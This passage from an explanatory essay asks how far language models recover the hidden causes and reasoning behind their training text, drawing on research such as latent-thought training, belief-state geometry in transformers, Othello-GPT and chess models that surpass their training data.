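Identifying an author can also take little insight into the person. Posts disclose employers, cities and interests, and a system can narrow down the author considerably by extracting and combining these details. It could identify who wrote a post about rescuing a hollandaise without being able to infer how she discovered the remedy. Researchers also ran the experiments on finished assistants, which they asked to identify people. The results show that the information is in the text and that a model can extract it on request, but they don't show that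 a base model uses it when predicting the next token.

### Filling in the missing thoughts

If finished text leaves out the author's thinking, a model could perhaps reconstruct some of it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They suggest that people learn a lot from a single research paper partly because, as they read, they reconstruct the author's thinking. Language models normally train on the compressed text alone, which may be one reason they need so much of it.

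To test this idea, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, read short passages from mathematical web pages and write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. For example, one page described a statistical technique whose first step was to subtract the average from the data. The model wrote that without this step, the measured variation would partly reflect the average.

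Ruan and colleagues then continued training a model with 1.1 billion weights on 480 million tokens of original text plus the added thoughts. The thought sometimes came before its passage and sometimes after it, so the model learned both to use thoughts to predict text and to infer thoughts from text. For comparison, they trained copies of the same model on other material, with the same limit of 8 billion training tokens. They tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

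| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| About 17 times as much original text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the original text | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with added thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| Added thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

The added thoughts helped more than a much larger supply of original text. Part of the gain presumably came from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics, but it also wrote the paraphrases with reasoning steps, and those helped less. In the last row of the table, mixing the thoughts with unrelated text removed much of the gain on GSM8K but only a little of it on MATH. This version also removed the separation between thoughts and ordinary text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching thoughts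 to their passages. Still, a model can clearly learn a lot of mathematics from such thoughts without learning which passages they explain.

In another experiment, the small model wrote most of the thoughts itself. It began with a limited amount of text that GPT-4o-mini had annotated, then produced four candidate thoughts for each new passage. A program chose among the candidates at random, in proportion to a weight. With z for the thought and x for the passage, the weight is

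w = p(z, x) / q(z | x).

The numerator is the probability the model gives to the thought and the passage together. It is high if the thought is likely on its own and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model produces that thought after seeing the passage. Dividing by it corrects for the model producing some thoughts more often than others. Ruan and colleagues then retrained the model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process, and its MATH scores improved over three rounds.

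This formula doesn't include what the author thought. Suppose the passage is "52 − 17 = 45". Two candidate thoughts are "I took the smaller digit from the larger" and "I borrowed ten and forgot to reduce the next column". Both make the answer certain, so the passage gives no reason to prefer either. With enough candidates, the choice depends on which thought the model assigns a higher probability in general. If most children who write 45 forget to reduce the next column, the program will usually attribute that mistake to Max too, as his instructor did.

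The added thoughts are also tidier than real thinking. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to write step-by-step derivations, whereas a person working out the same result may have guessed, got stuck and started again. A clean derivation may well be better training material than an accurate history, so the higher test scores aren't evidence that the reconstruction was accurate. Researchers could test its accuracy by comparing the added thoughts with authors' drafts, or with recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. A model's own reasoning trace may likewise differ from the computation that produces its answer.

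Even so, Ruan and colleagues provide evidence for a more modest kind of recovery. Finished text leaves out steps that would justify it, and a model can often supply steps that work. Those steps may be all that someone learning mathematics needs, but they are only a hypothesis about how a particular mathematician reached her result.

### Models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses suggests a deeper limit, that models transmit what people found out but don't take part in finding it out. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises a vast number of facts about what people want and what things cost to produce, and buyers can act on it without knowing any of them. The summary is "lossy", meaning that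 it leaves out most of the detail, so nobody can work backwards from the price to all the facts behind it. Farrell and colleagues think a large model summarises human culture in a similar way.

People and other animals, by contrast, perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that cultural technologies depend on these abilities, because without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. They don't think larger versions of current AI models will have these abilities, though they allow that some future AI system could.

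Someone who sees many prices over many years may be able to tell whether a mine has closed or demand has grown, even though nobody can tell from one price rise. In the same way, a well-chosen set of answers reveals Max's rule, though one wrong answer leaves it uncertain. A lossy summary can preserve a great deal about some processes and nothing about others, so knowing that a summary is lossy isn't enough to know what can be recovered from it.

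The distinction between transmitting and finding out is more useful. A model trained on thousands of worksheets by children like Max might learn his rule and apply it correctly to new problems. It would then have recovered his procedure, but it would also pass on his mistake. To discover the mistake, somebody has to check the answers, for example by adding 253 to 284 and getting 537, not 437. A system can make this check without access to the outside world, and training on checked answers rewards a model for getting such things right. But to find out whether a fresh yolk rescues a split hollandaise, someone has to try it at some point.

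The view is therefore strongest for questions that only observation can settle, and weakest for mathematics and programming. Farrell and colleagues say little about this difference. They write that models "simply sample and generate text", which describes the output but ignores what later training has selected for. They mention models that write reasoning traces, but only to point out that these traces also often start from a conversation with a person. One could add in their defence that people choose the problems and write the programs that check the answers, so part of the inquiry is still human.

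Their own examples also allow for a cultural technology that does more than pass things on. No trader knows the price of a good before the market has set it, and they hope that models will reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual has seen. The claim they reject most firmly is that models are agents. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, restates the view and calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A system could discover something new without being self-motivated, so a discovery by a model would count against the claim that models only transmit, but not against the claim that they aren't agents.

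Farrell and colleagues make one testable prediction, that models will be most accurate in situations common in the training text and least accurate in rare or new ones. The models trained on text from before 1931 fit the prediction well, since they managed only very simple Python programs. The experiments with invented languages fit it less well, because a model that wrote a reasoning trace did fairly well even on the translation task that ruled out copying from the prompt.

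## Whether predicting text requires modelling what produced it

A text can contain evidence about the process that produced it without a learner needing that evidence to predict the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks a learner does need it, and said in a 2023 podcast that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation (quoted in Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). Texts depend on their causes, so a model that tracks those causes should predict better than one that knows only which words tend to follow which. Since training favours whatever predicts better, it should push a model towards tracking the causes.

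### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, used a version of this argument against the assumption that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8633 = 89 × 97", but a model predicting that text from left to right gets 8633 first and has to find its factors. If the two primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the result on an ordinary computer. Hashes pose the same problem. A hash is a scrambled code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it, so a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its original text, is much harder to predict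 than to write.

Human mistakes are a less artificial example. A person can make a mistake without foreseeing it, but a model predicting that person's text has to work out which mistake they will make. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who plays a careless character by guessing his errors, without being careless herself. He concluded that the training task is harder than being a person, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do.

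Yudkowsky's examples show that predicting text perfectly would take more than human ability. But a model can have a low average loss while failing on every list of large primes, so the examples don't establish how capable any actual model becomes. He later explained that he had meant only to rebut the assumption that the task requires no more than human ability.

### What a limited predictor would learn

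Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a perfect predictor would be far more capable than a person, but thought this revealed little about models that are nowhere near perfect. He imagined playing rock paper scissors when you can see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without having learned anything about encryption.

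Christiano thought the more important question was whether a model does its most useful thinking when it works out what people will write or when it copies the steps they take. He suggested comparing two ways of using a model to forecast the news. The model could predict the outcome directly, or predict what a person would write while thinking the question through and then use that person's conclusion. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from having learned people's steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

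Models tend to solve more problems when they write out steps. This is some evidence of copying, though in current models, training on checked answers may also explain the improvement.

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, objected to comparing the difficulty of the two tasks. Human brains also predict what the senses will report. Doing this perfectly would require understanding almost everything in the observable universe, but nobody concludes that people understand that much. Kulveit argued that people and models both have limited resources and use them where prediction is easy. If someone makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, the easiest way to predict it may be to simulate the process that causes it. If the mistakes are random, trying to predict each one isn't worth the effort.

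On this view, a model learns about the causes of a text to the extent that they make the text easier to predict. Max, the boy who always took the smaller digit from the larger, followed a rule that fits in one sentence and gives his answer to every subtraction problem. A learner with limited memory would do better to store the rule than a long list of his answers. But it would gain little from modelling why he drew a particular doodle in the margin.

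### An author of unknown type

A small example shows what prediction requires. Suppose each text is a series of yes-or-no answers by one author. Half the authors are type A and write "yes" with probability 0.9 each time. The rest are type B and write "yes" with probability 0.3 each time. The text doesn't include the author's type.

After two yeses, the odds that the author is of type A are 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 to 1. The probability that the next answer is "yes" is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

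| Answers so far | Odds of A to B | Probability of "yes" next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.60 |
| one yes | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| two yeses | 9 to 1 | 0.84 |
| one yes, one no | 3 to 7 | 0.48 |
| two noes | 1 to 49 | 0.31 |

A model's average loss on the next token has two parts. If p(t) is the true probability of each token t, and q(t) is the probability the model gives it, then

expected loss = −Σ p(t) log₂ q(t) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

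H(p) is the entropy of the data, the loss that would remain even if the model's probabilities matched the true ones. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the data, which is zero if they match and positive otherwise. After two yeses, the entropy is about 0.63 bits. A model that did not use the earlier answers and always gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 would have an expected loss of about 0.83 bits. Training can remove only the difference of 0.20 bits.

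A program could also count the yeses and noes and look up the next probability in a version of the table without the middle column. It would have no entry for types of author, but it would predict exactly as well as a program that works out the odds. Both would have a divergence of zero and the same loss, because the loss depends only on the predicted distribution, not on how a program arrives at it.

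There may be no types to discover. All authors could be alike, each looking back at her own answers and writing "yes" with the probability in the last column. These authors would produce every possible text exactly as often as the mixture of types A and B does. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by writing the first two answers herself, but a learner that only reads finished texts can't do this. If the experimenter wrote "yes" twice, authors who look back would continue with "yes" 84 percent of the time, while authors of fixed type would still do so 60 percent of the time on average.

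A weaker version of Sutskever's claim is therefore true. A perfect predictor must distinguish any two texts that are likely to continue differently, so it needs any information about their causes that affects what comes next. It may hold that information as a summary of the text so far, without representing the causes themselves. Astronomers similarly predicted the positions of planets for centuries without a law of gravity, and researchers have since tested neural networks on planetary orbits.

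Counting works here because there are only two types of author and two possible answers. Real authors differ in many ways that affect thousands of words, and no table of counts could cover them all. This makes it more plausible that a model of limited size would represent some of the causes of the text, but experiments are needed to find out which ones.

### Predictors, imitators and simulators

Yudkowsky insisted on calling language models predictors because he thought "imitator" and "simulator" suggested the wrong things about how they work. The pseudonymous writer janus had popularised "simulator" in 2022, comparing a model to the laws of physics. In this comparison, the model determines how a text unfolds from any starting point, and the characters in the text are distinct from the model, just as people are distinct from the laws of physics.

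For a base model, "predictor" describes the training task, "imitator" describes its output's resemblance to human text, and "simulator" describes what happens when a program repeatedly feeds that output back in as input. All three words fit assistants less well, because post-training rewards more than matching human text. Thinking of a model as an imitator may lead people to expect its abilities to stop at the human level, while thinking of it as a predictor may lead them to expect that it has learned how people work by observing them.

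Calling a model a "simulator" need not imply much about its mechanism, as the counting program shows. Suppose the program generates a long series of answers, choosing each one according to its table and adding it to the counts. In about half of the runs, the share of yeses will settle at nine in ten, and in the other half at three in ten. Each run looks as if the program had picked a type of author at the start and answered as that type throughout, although it contains no types. A model may likewise write consistently as a gloomy cook without containing anything that corresponds to a cook.

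### Hidden states in small transformers

To investigate which mechanism training tends to produce, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state, without implying that a network has beliefs in the ordinary sense. In the example of the two types of author, the belief state after two yeses is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

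One of their illustrations is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random digit is next. If she sees 1 followed by 0 instead, she knows that the next digit is one of the fixed ones, but not which. In both cases, the next digit has a 50 percent chance of being 0, but only in the first case does she know that the digit after it will be 0. A predictor that treated the two cases the same would do just as well on the next digit and worse on the one after. It is less obvious that a transformer has to distinguish them, since it can look back at the earlier tokens.

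Shai and colleagues tested transformers on a process that emits two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Five hidden states are enough to generate these sequences, but an ideal observer passes through 36 belief states while predicting them. This is a precise example of Yudkowsky's point that prediction can be harder than generation.

Shai and colleagues then compared distances between belief states with distances between the network's internal representations of them. The two matched closely, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in the next-token predictions matched the internal distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network represented situations differently even when they implied the same prediction for the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity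 of all the layers.

Another process had three hidden states, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activity on which the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and held for sequences they had not used in the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the pattern disappeared.

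This is good evidence that the networks encoded everything about the past that mattered for the future, but weaker evidence that they represented the hidden process. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and the networks' activity matches the simplest of them, whatever produced the data. The counting program also shows how a summary of the text can look like a belief about its author. Each yes multiplies the odds of type A by 3 and each no divides them by 7, so the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the two counts. A linear probe could read this logarithm from a network that only counted yeses and noes.

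However, Shai and colleagues report that someone built a transformer by hand that perfectly predicts the sequences with the two random digits without encoding the belief states linearly. Training therefore seems to favour some mechanisms over others, even when they achieve the same loss.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of this. They ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, also strongly tended to track the processes separately.

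They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made uncertainty about one process depend on uncertainty about the others, so tracking them separately now made the predictions worse. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. If large models learn in a similar way, they might separate an author's dialect from her mood because this is easy to learn, not only because it improves their predictions.

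Authors also respond to one another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from processes that influence each other, as people do in a conversation, and found separate representations of each process. When they changed the network's activity to encode a different belief about one of the processes, its predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to those of an ideal observer with that belief. So the network was using the representation in this case, which the earlier regression could not show. The method did not work for every process they tried.

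Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other. So finding that such a description fits a network's activity doesn't show that agents produced the data.

### Looking for belief states in a large model

In these experiments, the researchers had built the processes and knew which hidden states to look for. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched without such a list for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with 9 billion weights. Levinson looked for groups of internal features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, as belief states about three or four hidden possibilities would, and found 13 candidate groups.

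Such a shape can arise without representing uncertainty, for instance if each feature handles a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. According to the main text, none of three randomly assembled comparison groups passed, but a table caption lists one as passing.

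Levinson also tried to steer the model's writing by pushing its activity towards particular corners. Only one of the five groups that had passed the prediction test responded well. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person. But it had passed the prediction test only near those corners, where the model would be almost certain which possibility was true, and a representation of uncertainty should be most useful between them. The group scored 0.42 for steering, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are too weak to show that large models represent ordinary text in this way.

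### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have also tried to work out what a good predictor must represent, whatever text it has learned from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove that, under certain assumptions,

f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b.

Here x is the text so far, and f(x) is the vector from which the language model calculates its next-token probabilities. The theorem's model of text includes hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment. The term log p(c | x) is a list of the log probabilities of each possible combination of these concepts, given the text. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector, so each number in f(x) is a weighted sum of these log probabilities plus a constant. In the example of the two types of author, the list would have two entries, one for each type.

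The main assumptions are these:

- Discrete concepts generate the text, and the next token depends on the earlier text only through them.
- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities, which would take enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training.
- The vectors that the model uses for different tokens are varied enough to span the whole space of representations.
- The text and its next token together leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced them.
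- Changing from one token to another in a certain reference set changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The requirement of varied vectors is mild, but requiring the text to leave almost no doubt about what lies behind it assumes much of what is in dispute. The worksheet answer 52 − 17 = 45 doesn't determine which mistake the child made, and two yeses leave a 10 percent chance that the author is of type B. The assumption that only concepts connect the next token to earlier text is also demanding, because the concepts would have to include details such as the name of a character introduced a page earlier. That makes them less like the topics and sentiments that people have in mind.

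Even if the assumptions hold, the matrix can discard information. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, far more than the entries in a model's vector, so it may be impossible to recover the probability of each combination from the vector.

Nobody knows the true concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues tested the theorem indirectly. They used 27 word pairs that differ in one respect, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. In several families of models, the direction from one word's vector to the other's nearly matched the direction a linear classifier used to tell the two words apart, and matched the classifiers for other pairs less well. This result fits the theorem but supports it only weakly, because a classifier fitted to two words tends to use the difference between them whether or not the theorem holds.

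Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study how much two models that make identical predictions must have in common. Their internal vectors may differ, because a model's predictions depend on multiplying its vector for the text by its vector for each possible next token. Doubling all the text vectors and halving all the token vectors therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. Marconato and colleagues prove that a linear transformation must still relate the parts of the two models' vectors that affect the predictions. They also prove that, under further conditions, certain patterns occur either in all models that make the same predictions or in none. One such pattern is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

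Matching predictions therefore constrain what a model represents just before its output. But the proof covers only the final vectors, which networks could calculate in many ways. One network might do so by weighing up types of author and another by counting.

### Surpassing the people in the training data

Models trained on human chess games can sometimes outperform the best players they learned from, which we might not expect if models could only imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a certain skill rating. The training data contained only lists of moves and results, not board positions or the rules. One model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass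 those players.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses among the model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns it. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model at temperature 1 plays like an average of the players it learned from, and so can't beat the best of them. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.

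A low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose that, in some position, every player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and makes each of six different blunders 10 percent of the time. A model that matched these probabilities would also play the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1. At a very low temperature, it would play the best move almost every time, because that move is still the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small share of positions.

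These results show that a model trained to predict people can surpass them. They are only weak evidence that the model has learned how people think, because voting can cancel out blunders without any information about what caused them. Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. If most of a class subtracts as Max does, the most probable answer to 52 − 17 will be 45 at any sampling temperature. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models surpassed their sources only when the training data were diverse enough.

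Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of improvement skill denoising and describe two others. They study all three by training GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about a made-up world. In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts had 20 percent of the facts right, and they made different mistakes. The model got over 80 percent of the facts right when it always chose the most probable answer, but it was only about as accurate as a single expert when it sampled at temperature 1.

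In skill selection, a model does well on many subjects because it has learned about each one mainly from people who know it. This can work even if everyone else shares the same misconception, but only if experts write more about their subjects than other people do. A model could benefit from this without identifying the experts, because their answers would be more common in the training text.

Skill generalization requires more than voting or choosing the right expert, because no expert has given the answer. One expert might know that the capital of an invented country is Morvane, and another that the mayor of Morvane is Tilda Oss, while nobody knows both facts. A model that combined them could name the mayor of the country's capital, although none of its sources could. Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to do this if storing single facts in a form it can combine is simpler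 than memorising every combination. Such a model would have learned something about how the facts behind the texts are related, but it wouldn't need to know how any of the experts learned them.

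## What trained models represent about the world behind their data

A network can predict where a planet will go next by working out the force on it or by fitting a curve to its past positions. Both methods can give almost the same predictions, so researchers have to look at the network's internal activity or test it on something new to find out which one it has learned. They have done this most thoroughly with board games and simulated orbits, because they know exactly what produced the data there.

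### Information, use and error

Engineers often call any internal activity that correlates with an input a "representation". Philosophers usually use the word only when, as with the frog's nerve cell, the activity carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the activity can be wrong. The experiments on subject-verb agreement used a probe to test whether the activity carried information, and erased that information to test whether the model used it.

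Millière and Buckner also describe a test for misrepresentation, drawing on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If it has misrepresented the subject, the probe should read "plural" from its activity, and pushing that activity towards "singular" should correct the verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Giulianelli and colleagues, who made a network's verbs more accurate by editing the activity their probe had identified. The test assumes that the function of this activity is to track the subject's number. It could have that function if training selected it because tracking number helps to predict verbs.

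### A board the network never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. It received no rules and no picture of the board. Each square was one of 60 tokens, and nothing indicated which squares were neighbours. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for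 the championship version and 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorising whole games can't explain this low error rate, because it rose only to 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window that can hear two people playing but can't see the board. If the crow started calling out legal moves, we would suspect that it was keeping track of the discs. But it might instead have noticed patterns in the sequence of calls, so we would want to look inside the crow to find out which it was doing.

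Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares. But a probe is a small network, and it might have worked out the board from traces of the moves. So they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, whose activity also contains traces of the moves. That probe was wrong about roughly a quarter of squares, so the first probe's lower error must have come from Othello-GPT's training.

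They then tested whether the network used this information:

1. They gave the network the moves of an unfinished game and had the probe read the board from its activity.
2. They chose one disc and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read the disc as the other colour. The list of moves stayed the same.
3. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the original disc.
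4. They worked out which moves would be legal on the edited board. If there were, say, eight, they compared them with the network's eight most probable moves. Each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed counted as an error.

Suppose black is to move, and three neighbouring squares in a line are empty, white and black, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, the move no longer traps anything in that line, so it is illegal unless it traps discs in another direction. If the move is now illegal, a network that relies on its encoded board should stop predicting it.

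Over 1,000 such edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the edited boards. In another 1,000 cases, Li and colleagues created boards that no legal game could reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions. These cases are especially good evidence because the network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games.

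A network can also encode the board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board from a one-layer version of the network, but found that only deeper versions used it to predict moves. Probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues had needed a nonlinear probe because linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe can't work out the disc's colour from this, because doing so requires combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is. When they trained linear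 probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour, accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 percent.

Linear probes can do little computation of their own, so this is better evidence that the network itself had worked out the board. It also made the edits simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activity in each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the older method. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors on average.

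Their success also suggests that a failed probe may show only that the researchers chose the wrong categories. People naturally describe an Othello board in terms of black and white, but a network may represent the same facts in different categories.

From about halfway through the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. This suggests that the network doesn't always work out the full board before finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has shortcuts for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But edits to the network's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

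Researchers have found this result in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that all seven learned very similar features of the board.

### Local rules and global coherence

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that Othello-GPT seemed to work out the state of the board by applying many separate rules, each about a small part of it. For example, when a player takes square A4 while B4 and C4, the next two squares in the same line, are occupied, one rule shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is often right, because the move may have captured those discs. When it is wrong, other rules usually correct the mistake in later layers.

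Finding legal moves also seemed to involve many local checks. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and found single units in the network that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other units responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is useful because a corner can't be a legal move at the start of a game. Their best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it also contained a single compact algorithm.

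This finding doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the network can encode the board and use it no matter how it computes it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

Readers of the 2024 post also questioned what the local rules show. The obvious algorithm replays the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers and must do most of the work in parallel. One reader pointed out that even a simple program can look like a mass of unrelated checks when a parallel machine runs it. So many local rules are fairly weak evidence that the network lacks a coherent model of the game. It would be more useful to know whether the rules together represent the board consistently.

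Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts that a network trained on championship games failed. It would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small share of its moves with other legal moves, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. A network trained on random games did not have these problems. But Cao and colleagues found that the total probability such a network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches about 7 percent by move 58. The earlier error rate of 0.01 percent counted only the network's top prediction.

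People use "world model" in several senses, and the Othello results support some better than others. In the least demanding sense that Millière and Buckner describe, a world model is an internal structure that matches the structure of some domain and that the system relies on to succeed. Othello-GPT has one. A globally coherent model must also respect the constraints of the whole domain, such as that the same board allows the same moves however the players reached it. Othello-GPT comes closer to this after training on random games than after training on championship games. In the most demanding sense, the system must be able to use its model to simulate possible moves before choosing one. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. Training on random games would do little to encourage it, because thinking ahead doesn't help to predict random moves.

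### Chess players and their skill

Records of human chess games contain information about the players as well as the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on the written records of 16 million human games from Lichess to predict each game one character at a time.

Karvonen used linear probes to read what was on each square and to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. He trained the same kinds of probes on networks with random weights.

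| Network | Squares correct | Skill group correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Probes reached about 70 percent accuracy even on networks with random weights, which makes the results for skill less striking. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 also made the task easier. When Karvonen instead had a probe estimate the exact rating, it was off by an average of 150 points on the trained network and 215 points on one with random weights.

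The edits are more informative. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square. After the edit, 92 percent of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Only about 41 percent would have been legal without the edit, because the network often moved the missing piece. However, the edits had side effects, and one that deleted a pawn also made the network's encoding of other pawns less distinct.

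To change a network's skill at chess, Karvonen took its average activity during games between strong players and subtracted the average during games between weak ones. Adding this vector raised the larger network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish only from 70 to 72 percent, while subtracting it lowered the win rate to 12 percent. The improvement is better evidence than the drop that the vector is related to skill, because almost any damage to a network might make it play worse.

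The edit helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's win rate from 17 percent to 43 percent. Karvonen suggests that the network was predicting weak play because the strange opening looked like that of weak players. If so, the network was much like the ideal predictor in the example of the two types of author, which uses the author's first answers to update the odds between the types. This is good evidence that a network can learn something about an author's traits and use it in prediction, though we learn little from it about how strong players choose their moves.

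The wins don't show that the network plans, either. A network that had learned which moves strong players tend to make in similar positions could beat a weak opponent without looking ahead. To show planning, researchers would need to find encodings in the network of positions that haven't yet occurred, change them, and see whether the network chose a different move.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

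An inductive bias probe gives a network small amounts of data about a new task and examines how it generalises, without reading the network's activity. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to draw some conclusions and not others when the data allow many.

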